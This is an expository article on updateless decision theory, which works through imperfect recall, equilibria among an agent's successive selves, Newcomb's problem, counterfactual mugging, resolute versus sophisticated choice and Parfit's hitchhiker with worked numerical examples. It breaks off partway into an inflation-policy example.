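# Updateless decision-making and equilibrium among an agent's successive selves

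## What are policies, decision points and equilibria?

An updateless agent works out which plan, covering every situation it might meet, looked best before it had observed anything. It then follows that plan whatever it has learned since. The standard textbook agent instead revises its probabilities after each observation and picks the act with the highest expected utility under the revised probabilities. In most everyday problems the two procedures lead to the same acts, but they can differ when the agent forgets things or when someone else can predict what it would do. In those cases, it is an open question which procedure a rational agent should follow.

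Game theory is relevant to that question because an agent who acts at several moments resembles several players. Each moves with its own information, none can move for another, and all want the same outcome. Each player may or may not have reason to carry out its part of a plan that is good for the agent as a whole.

### A forecast and an umbrella

A commuter hears a forecast, "wet" or "fine", and then decides whether to carry an umbrella. The day turns out rainy or dry. Before she hears the forecast, she assigns a probability to each combination of forecast and weather, and she values the outcomes on a scale from 0 (soaked) to 10 (dry, with both hands free).

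| Forecast | Weather | Probability | Utility if she carries it | Utility if she leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wet | rain | 0.3 | 6 | 0 |
| wet | dry | 0.1 | 8 | 10 |
| fine | rain | 0.1 | 6 | 0 |
| fine | dry | 0.5 | 8 | 10 |

A decision tree shows the same facts in sequence. At the root, chance determines which of the four combinations occurs. Each of the four branches leads to a choice between carrying the umbrella and leaving it, and each path through the tree ends in a utility.

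The forecast is the commuter's observation. She cannot see the coming weather, so the two branches with a wet forecast look the same to her and together form one decision point. The two branches with a fine forecast form another. A decision point is a situation in which an agent must act, identified by what she knows at the time, and game theorists call it an information set. In the standard model, as set out in Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), the agent knows which information set she is at but not where she is inside it, so she cannot plan different actions for two branches in the same set.

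A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every observation the agent might make. (Game theorists say "strategy".) The probabilities in the table are the commuter's prior, the ones she holds before any observation in the problem. The expected utility of a policy is the average of the utilities it leads to, weighted by their probabilities, and an evaluation with the prior is an ex ante evaluation. With two forecasts and two actions there are four policies that do not randomise:

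| After "wet" | After "fine" | Ex ante expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| carry | leave | 1.8 + 0.8 + 0 + 5.0 = 7.6 |
| carry | carry | 1.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 4.0 = 7.2 |
| leave | leave | 0 + 1.0 + 0 + 5.0 = 6.0 |
| leave | carry | 0 + 1.0 + 0.6 + 4.0 = 5.6 |

The best policy is to carry the umbrella after a wet forecast and leave it after a fine one. Randomising would not improve on it, since a randomised policy here only averages the four values. Piccione and Rubinstein prove more generally that some policy without randomisation does at least as well as any randomised policy, provided no decision point can occur twice in a single course of events. They credit this result to a 1957 paper by Isbell.

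The commuter could instead wait for the forecast and then decide. In Bayesian updating, she discards the combinations her observation rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. A wet forecast had probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so after hearing it she gives rain a probability of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Carrying the umbrella is then worth 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 8 = 6.5, and leaving it is worth 2.5. After a fine forecast, the probability of rain is 0.1/0.6, or one in six, so carrying the umbrella is worth about 7.67 and leaving it is worth about 8.33. She therefore carries the umbrella after a wet forecast and leaves it after a fine one, as the best policy requires.

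### Why planning and updating usually agree

The agreement is not an accident of the numbers. Write π for a policy, *o* for an observation, *s* for a state of the weather and *u* for utility. The ex ante expected utility of π is

$$U(\pi)=\sum_{o}P(o)\sum_{s}P(s\mid o)\,u(s,\pi(o)).$$

The inner sum is the expected utility of the action π(*o*) after updating on *o*, and it depends on π only through that action. The total is therefore a sum of separate terms, one per observation. The wet forecast contributes 0.4 × 6.5 = 2.6 if the commuter carries the umbrella and 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0 if she leaves it, whatever she would do after a fine forecast. She maximizes the total by maximizing each term, and the factor P(*o*) does not affect which action is best unless it is zero.

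The same holds for an agent that acts many times, if it has perfect recall and its environment responds only to acts it actually performs. A policy that is optimal ex ante is then also optimal at every decision point the agent reaches with positive probability under that policy.

Perfect recall means that the agent never forgets what it knew or did. Piccione and Rubinstein define it through the agent's experience, the sequence of decision points it has met and actions it has taken: any two histories in the same decision point must contain the same experience. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some decision point D, which the best policy reaches with positive probability, the agent could do better according to its updated beliefs if it changed its plan from D onwards. Because the agent will remember having been at D, it can reach the later decision points on that route only through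 D. The change therefore affects neither the histories that bypass D nor the probability of reaching D. It raises the ex ante expected utility by the gain at D times the probability of reaching D, which contradicts the assumption that the original policy was the best one.

This argument does not apply to decision points of probability zero. A bad instruction for a situation that never arises does not lower a policy's ex ante value, so an optimal policy can contain one.

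Economists have mostly assumed perfect recall, under which the timing of a decision hardly matters. In a reply to commentators, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) list questions that the usual model leaves unanswered, including whether a decision maker can change her strategy while carrying it out, and whether she can then change it again. They note that with perfect recall the answers make no difference to optimal behaviour. Perfect recall also makes the best policy easier to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) cite an algorithm that, with perfect recall, finds the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. They show that without perfect recall it is NP-hard even to decide whether some policy attains a given expected utility.

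Imperfect recall breaks the proof at the step about later decision points. Suppose the commuter hears the forecast at breakfast but has forgotten it by noon, when she leaves for work. She now has one noon decision point for all four branches and must treat them alike. Always carrying the umbrella yields 7.2 and never carrying it yields 6.0, so the best policy is to carry it. Yet at breakfast on a day with a fine forecast, she would like to change the noon instruction to "leave it", because by her updated beliefs leaving it is worth 8.33 and carrying it 7.67. She cannot change the instruction only for days with a fine forecast, and changing it for all days would be a mistake ex ante. Battigalli (1997) identifies this feature of imperfect recall, that a plan that was optimal ex ante need not be time consistent even though preferences over outcomes stay fixed. The most extreme form of imperfect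 recall is absentmindedness, in which a single decision point can occur twice in one course of events, as for a driver who cannot tell whether he has already passed the first exit.

The other condition, that the environment responds only to acts performed, is easier to overlook because the formula above already assumes it. The probabilities P(*o*) and P(*s* | *o*) do not depend on π, and the utility after one observation does not depend on what the agent would have done after a different one. Suppose the commuter has a friend who predicts her perfectly. On days with a fine forecast, the friend brings her a present worth 5 units of utility, but only if she would have left her umbrella at home after a wet forecast. The two policies that leave the umbrella at home after a wet forecast each gain 0.6 × 5 = 3. Never carrying it rises from 6.0 to 9.0 and becomes the best policy. But on a day with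 a wet forecast she cannot get a present, and by her updated beliefs carrying the umbrella is still worth 6.5, against 2.5 for leaving it. The piece of the sum for the fine forecast now depends on her action after the wet one, so she can no longer maximise the pieces separately.

In every later case where the best policy conflicts with the best act at a given moment, the conflict arises because one of these two conditions fails.

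### Equilibrium in a game with two moves

With more than one player, the best action for each may depend on what the others do, so the standard becomes equilibrium rather than optimality. *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne, 2004) gives an example in which a challenger, such as a firm, may enter a market or stay out. If it enters, the incumbent may acquiesce or fight. If the challenger stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters and the incumbent acquiesces, the challenger gets 2 and the incumbent gets 1. If it enters and the incumbent fights, both get 0.

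A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. The entry game has two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises. In the first, the challenger enters and the incumbent acquiesces. In the second, the challenger stays out and the incumbent's strategy is to fight if the challenger enters. The second is an equilibrium because the challenger would get 0 instead of 1 by entering, and the incumbent, who never has to move, gets 2 whatever its strategy is.

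The equilibrium in which the challenger stays out rests on a threat that the incumbent would have no reason to carry out, because once the challenger has entered, the incumbent gets 0 from fighting and 1 from acquiescing. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats. A subgame is what remains of the game after some history of play, and a set of strategies is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In this game, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is the one in which the challenger enters and the incumbent acquiesces.

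Backward induction finds this equilibrium by starting at the end. If the challenger enters, the incumbent acquiesces. The challenger anticipates this and enters, because entering then yields 2 and staying out yields 1. The method needs a last move to start from, and it may not give a definite answer when a player's best moves are tied. In Osborne's variant, the incumbent gets 1 from either fighting or acquiescing, so backward induction doesn't determine which response the challenger should expect.

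This requires strategies to cover situations that the strategies themselves rule out. Osborne suggests reading an instruction for such a situation as a plan for what to do after a mistake. The model must also specify whether players can change their plans during the game. In a strategic game, players choose a whole plan at the outset and cannot change it later, whereas in an extensive game, which is represented as a tree, they can change their minds as events unfold. An updateless agent and an agent who updates differ in a similar way, but in a game with only one player.

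Selten (1975) introduced the name "subgame perfect" in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. He had earlier called these equilibria "perfect", but decided that the word had been premature because difficulties with unreached parts of a game remained. Those difficulties led to the stricter notions of trembling-hand perfect and sequential equilibrium. Watson (2025) explains in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* that these notions require a strategy to be optimal at all of a player's information sets, not only ex ante.

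### One person as several players

A device in Harold Kuhn's 1953 paper on extensive games lets us apply these ideas to a single person. According to Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, Kuhn imagined an agent for each information set of a player, to "personalize the interpretation", though the idea was not central to his theory. Selten's 1975 paper gave these agents a formal role in the agent normal form, which represents the game as one where each agent chooses independently. If there is only one person, all her agents share her payoff. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a more literal version, again from Isbell, as a reading of imperfect recall. The decision maker is an organisation whose members share the same interests and act on separate instructions, and the strategy is the collection of those instructions.

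For the commuter, the device yields two players, called her selves. Each self is the commuter as she acts at one decision point, either after a wet forecast or after a fine one. The table of four policies above is then the payoff table of a game between the selves, in which both receive the same payoff. Under "carry after wet, leave after fine", neither self can gain by deviating alone. The wet-forecast self would lower the common payoff from 7.6 to 6.0, and the fine-forecast self would lower it to 7.2. The best policy is therefore a Nash equilibrium among the selves. A policy is a multiselves equilibrium if no self can gain by deviating from it while the others keep to it. The umbrella problem has only one such equilibrium, because each self has an action that is better whatever the other does.

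A policy with the highest ex ante expected utility is always a multiselves equilibrium if each self's deviation counts for every occurrence of its decision point, because any profitable deviation by one self would produce a better policy. Tewolde and colleagues prove this for trees with imperfect recall. They also show that the converse fails by giving an equilibrium with lower expected utility than the best policy. Treating the agent as separate selves therefore changes the problem slightly. *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* describes a player's agents as acting cooperatively in the original extensive game but independently in the agent normal form.

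### Two ways to value an act

The phrase "the expected utility of an act" needs further explanation when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. There are two main accounts of what the phrase means in such cases.

An agent follows causal decision theory (CDT) if it chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. When a CDT agent compares acts, it assigns the same probability to anything they cannot influence. An agent follows evidential decision theory (EDT) if it chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing that act. Because an EDT agent treats the act as evidence, it may assign an already settled fact different probabilities given different acts.

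The two theories give different answers to Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and a second box is opaque. The agent may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put 1,000,000 dollars in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both.

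Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and utility equals money. Under EDT, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars, and taking both is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000. An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box, and would do so for any accuracy above 50.05%. Under CDT, the choice cannot change whether the opaque box is full. If *q* is the probability that it is full, taking one box is worth *q* × 1,000,000 dollars and taking both is worth exactly 1,000 more, for every *q*, so an agent who follows CDT takes both. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

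Once the commuter has heard the forecast, carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor is a sign of it. CDT and EDT therefore give her the same numbers, so she does not have to choose between the theories.

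## What does it mean to decide without updating?

Planning ahead and waiting for the forecast led the commuter to the same acts. When the two procedures lead to different acts, the difference comes from the probabilities the agent uses to value its options.

An updateful agent, the textbook kind, conditions on its observations and then evaluates its actions. An updateless agent evaluates its actions under the prior and uses its observations only to determine which part of its policy applies. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes an algorithm that calculates all expected utilities before it receives its first input. When an input arrives, the algorithm only looks up the output that the best policy assigns to that input.

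Despite the name, an updateless agent responds to what it sees. The updateless commuter listens to the forecast and acts on it, since her policy has different instructions for "wet" and "fine". She can also believe, once she has heard "wet", that rain is 75% likely. The only restriction is that she must use the prior rather than that number when she compares policies.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) gives an example in which an agent that never conditions on anything still produces the Bayesian answers. An urn holds five red and five white balls, which are drawn one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. A policy assigns a stated probability to every possible history of draws. The policy with the highest average score over all possible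 orders of the balls is to state the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. That is 5/10 before the first draw, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. Bayesian updating gives the same figures because what the agent states after "red, red" affects its score only in the orders that begin with two red balls, so the best probability to state is the fraction of those orders in which the next ball is red.

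### Counterfactual mugging

In March 2009, five months before Dai's post, Vladimir Nesov published *Counterfactual Mugging*, a problem in which the two procedures disagree, on the forum LessWrong (Nesov, 2009). *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) restates it with smaller sums. Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. If the coin lands on heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands on tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives the agent $100 if so and nothing otherwise. The agent knows these rules.

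The agent decides only once, after Omega has announced heads and asked for the money. Leaving randomisation aside, it has two possible policies, to pay or to refuse.

| Policy | Heads (probability 0.5) | Tails (probability 0.5) | Ex ante expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay when asked | −$10 | +$100 | $45 |
| refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Now suppose the coin has landed on heads. An updateful agent gives heads a probability of one, so paying is worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0. CDT and EDT agree on these values, because paying neither causes any benefit nor is evidence of one. An updateless agent pays. It also knows that the coin landed on heads and that it will never see the $100, but it compares the policies by their expected values before the flip, which are $45 for paying and $0 for refusing.

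In Nesov's original version, the agent is asked for $100 on tails and stands to receive $10,000 on heads, so the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss. Nesov rules out several ordinary reasons to pay. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it can't have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it refused. The offer comes only once, so the agent has no reputation to build. The coin also gives the same result in nearly all branches of a many-worlds universe, so the agent can't console itself that copies elsewhere collect the prize. Many people find it plainly irrational to pay under these conditions. The dispute is over whether an agent that knows more should still act on its earlier prior.

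Dai's post turned the answer "pay" into a general theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been discussing an unpublished "timeless decision theory" on the forum, and Dai put together an alternative from ideas then in circulation. He treats the agent as a program, S, that receives a string containing all its memories and sensory data and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs S, possibly in several places. When the agent chooses an output for a given input, it chooses what happens everywhere that S, or anything logically tied to S, handles that input.

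Counterfactual mugging takes only a few lines of code when written this way. Dai keeps Nesov's dollar amounts but has Omega ask for payment on heads. The agent starts with $100. In the heads branch, the world runs S on the input "heads" and deducts $100 if S outputs "pay". In the tails branch, it runs Omega's prediction of S on the same input and adds $10,000 if the predicted output is "pay". If the prediction is perfect, paying leaves the agent with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves $100 either way. Paying is therefore better by $4,950 on average, as in Nesov's version. The calculation still gives tails a probability of one half when S receives the input "heads". The approach became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT. *Updateless decision theories*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, credits Dai and Nesov jointly with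 inventing it.

### The term that drops out

*Updateless Decision Theory* (2025), a reference page on LessWrong, describes the updateless rule as the updateful rule with a single term removed. Let *o* be the observation the agent has made, *a* an action open to it, *u* its utility and π its policy. Both expectations below start from the same prior.

$$\text{updateful:}\qquad \text{choose } a \text{ to maximise } E[\,u \mid \pi(o)=a,\; o\,]$$

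$$\text{updateless:}\qquad \text{choose } a \text{ to maximise } E[\,u \mid \pi(o)=a\,]$$

The observation *o* appears twice in the updateful rule. In π(*o*) = *a*, it identifies the situation for which the agent is choosing a response. After the comma, it is evidence that rules out every possibility inconsistent with it. The updateless rule omits this second occurrence. In the mugging, where *o* is "heads", the updateful rule gives an expected value of −10 for paying and 0 for refusing, while the updateless rule gives 45 and 0.

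The updateless rule as written, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time. Dai later replaced it with UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy at once. The two versions can differ when the responses at several decision points have to fit together, but they agree on the mugging because it has only one decision point.

Dropping the final *o* makes the value of paying Omega depend on everything the prior allows for, including beings the agent turns out not to have met. Commenters on Nesov's post invented one called No-mega, which gives a prize to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent has a prior probability *p* of meeting No-mega, with a prize of $100, and a probability of 1 − *p* of meeting Omega. A policy of paying Omega is then worth 45(1 − *p*), and refusing is worth 100*p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below 9/29, or about 31%, a threshold that one of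 the commenters worked out for stakes in the same proportion. By the time Omega asks for the money, the agent knows that it has met Omega, but No-mega stays in the updateless calculation because its prize depends on how the agent would have answered Omega.

### A coin of unknown bias

An updateless agent that never conditions on anything may seem unable to learn. Demski and colleagues test this with a version of the mugging in which Omega shows the agent several demonstration flips before the official one. These flips are useful evidence because the coin's bias is unknown, and every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" is equally likely under the prior. If the official flip lands heads, Omega asks for $10 as before. What the agent should do then depends on how Omega decides whether to pay the $100 on tails.

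Suppose Omega considers only what the agent would have done after the demonstration flips it actually saw. Let *h* be the probability that the official flip lands on heads, given those demonstration flips. A policy of paying after them loses $10 with probability *h* and gains $100 with probability 1 − *h*, so it is worth

$$-10h+100(1-h)=100-110h,$$

which is positive when *h* is below 100/110, or 10/11. The best policy is to pay after demonstration flips that leave *h* below 10/11 and to refuse after those that push it higher.

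It takes strong evidence to push *h* over the threshold. If all biases are equally likely at the start, *h* equals the number of heads seen plus one, divided by the number of flips plus two (Laplace's rule of succession). Nine heads in ten flips give *h* = 10/12, and paying is worth about $8.33. Ten heads in ten flips give 11/12, just over the threshold, and paying is worth about −$0.83. The updateless agent therefore pays after nine heads and refuses after ten. It learns from the demonstration flips exactly as a Bayesian would, but it does not condition on the official flip. An updateful agent refuses in both cases because it also conditions on the official flip.

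Now suppose Omega averages instead. On tails, it hands over the $100 with a probability equal to the probability that the agent would pay, summed over all the demonstration flips the agent might have seen. Paying after a particular sequence of demonstration flips with prior probability *q* costs $10 with probability *qh*. It also raises the chance of the prize by *q* whenever the official flip lands on tails, whatever the demonstration flips were. Averaged over all biases, tails has probability ½, so the expected gain is *q* × ½ × 100 = 50*q*. The net value is *q*(50 − 10*h*), which is at least 40*q* because *h* cannot exceed one. The agent should therefore pay after every sequence, including ten heads in ten flips, and always paying is worth $45, just as it was with the fair coin.

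The agent has the same prior and sees the same flips in both versions. It conditions on the flips when Omega conditions on them in assessing the agent's policy, and disregards them when Omega averages over them.

### When an updateless agent behaves as if it had updated

Demski and colleagues generalise from this with an identity that holds for any prior. Let φ stand for a response the agent might adopt, such as "pay on heads". Then

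$$E[u\mid\varphi]=\sum_{o}P(o\mid\varphi)\,E[u\mid\varphi,\,o].$$

This is the sum from the umbrella problem, with one term, or branch, for each observation *o*, except that φ now appears throughout. In principle, the agent's response to one observation can change the probability and value of every branch.

If the agent's response in each branch affects only the value of that branch and not the probability of any branch, the agent can maximise each term separately, as the commuter could. This is the updateful rule. An updateless agent therefore behaves as if it had updated unless its response in one branch affects the value of another branch or the probability of any branch. Even then, the effect may not change the decision, and the agent can ignore it if it is negligible. Dai makes the corresponding point about a program S, which can leave out of its comparison any part of the world that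 never runs S on the present input and does not otherwise depend on the answer. S does not first have to set that part's probability to zero and rescale the rest.

Counterfactual mugging violates the condition on values, since paying on heads raises the value of the tails branch from $0 to $100. Threats violate the condition on probabilities. In an example on the LessWrong reference page, Alice has threatened to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, carrying out the threat only leaves her worse off. But if Bob can tell what sort of person she is, a policy of retaliating makes the theft less likely, and an updateless Alice weights the harm she would suffer from retaliating by the probability that she would have to do it. Likewise, in the entry game, if the challenger knows that the incumbent's policy is to fight, the probability of entry falls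 from one to zero and the incumbent gets 2 instead of 1. So an updateless player may keep to a strategy that subgame perfection excludes.

The conflict can arise even when the observation rules nothing out. Imagine a hundred people who share a bank account, cannot communicate and all reason alike (a variant of a problem devised by the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh). After a fair coin flip, Omega offers a deal to 99 of them, chosen at random, if the coin landed on heads, and to only one if it landed on tails. If those who are asked accept, the account loses $10 on heads and gains $100 on tails. Before the flip, a policy of accepting is worth $45. But a person who is asked gives heads a probability of 99%, so by her updated beliefs accepting is worth 0.99 × (−10) + 0.01 × 100 = −$8.90. This calculation leaves out the case in which she is not asked. In that case the coin has almost certainly landed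 on tails, someone else is accepting by the same policy, and the account can expect $98.90. The two cases are equally likely, and their average is $45. If Omega asked everyone on heads and nobody on tails, and used a prediction in place of the missing answer, the problem would become a counterfactual mugging.

Economic theory usually treats updating and consistent planning as belonging together. *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (Ghirardato, 2002) derives expected utility and Bayesian updating from a common set of axioms and proves how they relate to dynamic consistency, the requirement that an agent still prefer, when the time comes, the plan it preferred at the outset. The mugging does not refute such results, because it does not fit Leonard Savage's framework as it stands. In that framework, an act assigns a consequence to each state of the world, and what the act prescribes for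 one state has no influence on the consequence in another. "Pay on heads, do nothing on tails" is not an act in that sense, because the consequence on tails depends on the instruction for heads. The mugging does fit if each complete policy is treated as a single act, but then the only choice is the one made at the beginning, and the axioms do not determine whether to choose again after seeing heads.

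Arbital draws the same distinction in terms of which problems fairly test a decision rule. For an updateful rule, a problem is fair if the payoff depends only on how the agent behaves given the inputs it actually received. For an updateless rule, the payoff may also depend on how the agent would have behaved given other inputs. Omega is unfair by the first standard, since it rewards the agent on tails for what the agent would have done on heads.

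### Updateless versions of CDT and EDT

Deciding without updating leaves open what it means to suppose that the agent has a certain policy. The formulas above treat the policy as evidence, as EDT treats an act, but there is also a causal version. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(π) means that an outside intervention sets the policy to π, so everything the policy does not cause keeps its old probability. Updateless EDT chooses the policy that maximises E[*u* | π], and updateless CDT chooses the one that maximises E[*u* | do(π)], both under the prior. Dai's formulation is closer to the evidential version.

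Newcomb's problem shows that the two questions are separate. The agent observes nothing relevant before it chooses, so it has no observation to ignore. If the prior dates from after the predictor filled the boxes, updateless CDT takes both boxes, as ordinary CDT does, and updateless EDT takes one.

In counterfactual mugging, whether a CDT agent would commit to paying depends on when Omega makes its prediction. Suppose Omega predicts by scanning the agent and simulating it. According to the LessWrong reference page, a CDT agent would commit to paying if it could do so before the scan, because the commitment would cause the simulated agent to pay. After the scan it would refuse to commit, even if it did not yet know how the coin had landed. An EDT agent would commit at any time before it learned the result, because it regards its own choice as strong evidence about the simulated agent's choice.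 The page adds that this correlation is usually part of the problem's setup and does not follow from EDT itself.

Stastny (2023), in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, considers agents that begin with one of these theories and later become updateless. Suppose an agent becomes updateless on Monday and from then on evaluates policies with its Monday prior. It faces its choice on Wednesday. In the mugging, it learns only that day that it is the one who has to pay.

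| Agent | Newcomb's problem, prediction on Sunday | Mugging, prediction on Tuesday | Mugging, prediction on Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| updateful CDT | takes both boxes | refuses | refuses |
| updateful EDT | takes one box | refuses | refuses |
| CDT, updateless from Monday | takes both boxes | pays | refuses |
| EDT, updateless from Monday | takes one box | pays | pays |

The two updateless agents differ in the last column. Becoming updateless on Monday cannot affect a prediction made on Sunday, but it can be evidence of what that prediction was. Neither agent would pay if Omega had already announced the result and asked for the money on Sunday, because the Monday prior would then include the fact that they had lost the coin toss.

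An updateful agent can also pay if she takes seriously the possibility that she is the simulation. Suppose Omega runs one simulation on tails and none on heads, and the simulated agent's experience of being asked for $10 is the same as a real agent's on heads. An agent who has that experience may then give equal probability to being real on heads and simulated on tails. If she is real, paying loses $10. If she is simulated, paying wins $100 for the real agent outside. The expected value of paying is again $45, provided that she cares about the real agent's money as much as her own.

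## How should an earlier self plan for a later self who may choose differently?

An updateful agent who learns the rules of counterfactual mugging before the coin toss wants to be someone who pays on heads, but she knows that she will refuse once the coin has landed on heads. Economists have studied planners in this position since the 1950s, mostly people who spend more than they planned to.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagines a consumer who plans how to spread a fixed stock of wealth over time and may reconsider at any point. He will usually abandon his plan even though nothing unexpected happens, because he gives less weight to a pleasure the further away it is, and the distances shrink as time passes. If he doesn't notice this, he becomes what Strotz calls a spendthrift. If he does, he can precommit by removing later options or attaching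 a penalty to them. As examples, Strotz mentions savings clubs that pay poor interest and his own choice to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine. The consumer can also plan consistently by choosing the best plan among those he will actually carry out.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond reduced the problem to a small decision tree, which Lotito uses in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* to compare three kinds of planner. In it, a man is considering whether to take an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and then stop. His second choice is never to start, and his last is to become an addict. But if he starts, he will be addicted by the time he has to decide whether to stop, and he will then prefer to continue.

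A naive chooser adopts the plan he likes best and ignores the coming change in his preferences. He starts taking a drug, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated chooser predicts that he would not stop, so he rules that plan out and never starts. A resolute chooser starts and then stops when he planned to, although at that moment he would rather continue. Edward McClennen formalized resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). On his account, the agent's later actions follow the evaluation he made at the outset.

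The naive and the resolute chooser adopt the same plan, and both expect to follow it. Dong (2022), in *Incorporating different frameworks to interpret imperfect recall*, calls a planner "confident" if he believes his later selves will obey him, and "knowledgable" if he believes they will work out the best act for themselves. Both choosers are confident in this sense, but only the resolute chooser is right to be.

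Sophisticated choice is backward induction with the agent's selves as the players, so the resulting plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium among them. In Hammond's tree the only equilibrium is "never start, and continue if you have started". The resolute plan is not an equilibrium, because the later self would gain by continuing. These selves rank the outcomes differently, unlike the commuter's selves, who shared a payoff.

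Experimenters have found all three kinds of planner. John Hey and Gianna Lotito, in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, found that most subjects were naive or resolute and very few were sophisticated. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, found a resolute majority, a significant minority of sophisticated subjects and few naive ones. Resolute choice was common in both experiments, but the results differed on how the other subjects behaved.

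### Parfit's hitchhiker

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a case in which resolute choice greatly benefits the agent. A motorist has broken down in the desert, and the only other driver for miles stops. She has no money with her but could pay him in town. She cannot deceive him, and he will take her only if he can tell that she will pay. Suppose rescue is worth 10,000 to her and the driver wants 100. Once they reach town, he cannot make her pay.

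| Planner | In the desert | In town | Earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| naive | intends to pay | would keep the money | 0 |
| sophisticated | expects to keep the money | would keep the money | 0 |
| resolute | resolves to pay | pays | 9,900 |
| updateless | has a policy of paying | pays | 9,900 |

The naive planner's intention is sincere, but the driver foresees that she will drop it, so he leaves her behind. A driver who could read only her present intentions would take her to town, where she would change her mind and earn 10,000. The sophisticated planner would not get a ride even from that driver, because she can't sincerely intend something she knows she won't do. She can only look for a way to bind herself. If she could sign an enforceable contract at a cost of 50, she would earn 9,850, which is 50 less than the resolute planner earns.

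The driver's payoffs show which equilibrium the sophisticated planner ends up in. Suppose the detour costs him 20. By backward induction, she would keep the money once in town, so he drives on and both get 0. If he gave her the ride and she paid, she would get 9,900 and he would get 80. Subgame perfection, which ruled out an empty threat in the entry game, here rules out a promise that would have left both players better off.

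Paying can be the better policy even if the driver is fallible. If he judges her correctly with probability *p*, whichever policy she has, paying is worth 9,900*p* and keeping the money is worth 10,000(1 − *p*). Paying is better when *p* exceeds 10,000/19,900, or about 50.3%.

Like the resolute planner, the updateless planner pays, but she reasons differently. In town, the resolute planner sees that keeping the money would now be better but pays anyway. The updateless planner never makes that comparison, because she still evaluates both policies using the probabilities she had in the desert.

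Resolute choice and updatelessness also differ when there was no earlier moment of decision. A resolute agent needs a resolution to keep, and in Nesov's version of the mugging the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed. In *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, the philosopher Adrian Piper points to a footnote in which McClennen allows that an agent might consider what she would have resolved if she had thought about the matter in advance. An agent who always did this would be very nearly updateless.

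In another respect resolute choice is more permissive, because it leaves open how the agent should rank plans. McClennen developed it partly to defend people whose preferences violate expected utility theory, as in the economist Maurice Allais's paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, but no expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences.

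The first choice can be split into two stages. With probability 89% the agent receives $1 million. Otherwise she chooses between $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11. In advance she plans to take the million, since she is then certain to get $1 million. If she gets to choose, however, she may prefer the gamble when she considers it on its own. A resolute agent with these preferences takes the million as planned. An updateless agent, as defined here, has no such conflict, because she maximises expected utility and the 89% branch adds the same expected utility to both plans.

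### When only the information changes

The hitchhiker wants the same things in town as she did in the desert, but she now knows she has been rescued. Shefrin (2025) describes two ways people change their minds over time. They may put off a task again when its day arrives, or abandon a plan for handling risks as events unfold. In the first case what they want may have changed, while in the second they may only have learned something.

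If rational choice in town means updateful choice, the hitchhiker is a counterexample to an intuitive principle that the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz states in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*. According to this principle, a plan should be rational to choose in advance exactly when it is rational to carry out, provided that the agent's basic desires stay fixed, she updates by conditioning, and she knows that she will choose rationally at every point. The hitchhiker satisfies all these conditions.

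Governments can be in the hitchhiker's position. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that the best policy for a government to announce may not be the best one to carry out when the time comes. Inflation is the standard example. Suppose (the numbers are only an illustration) that a government gains one unit of utility for every percentage point by which inflation exceeds what the public expected, because surprise inflation raises employment for a while. It loses half the square of the inflation rate. If *x* is actual inflation and *e* is expected inflation, its payoff is

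$$(x-e)-\tfrac{1}{2}x^{2}.$$

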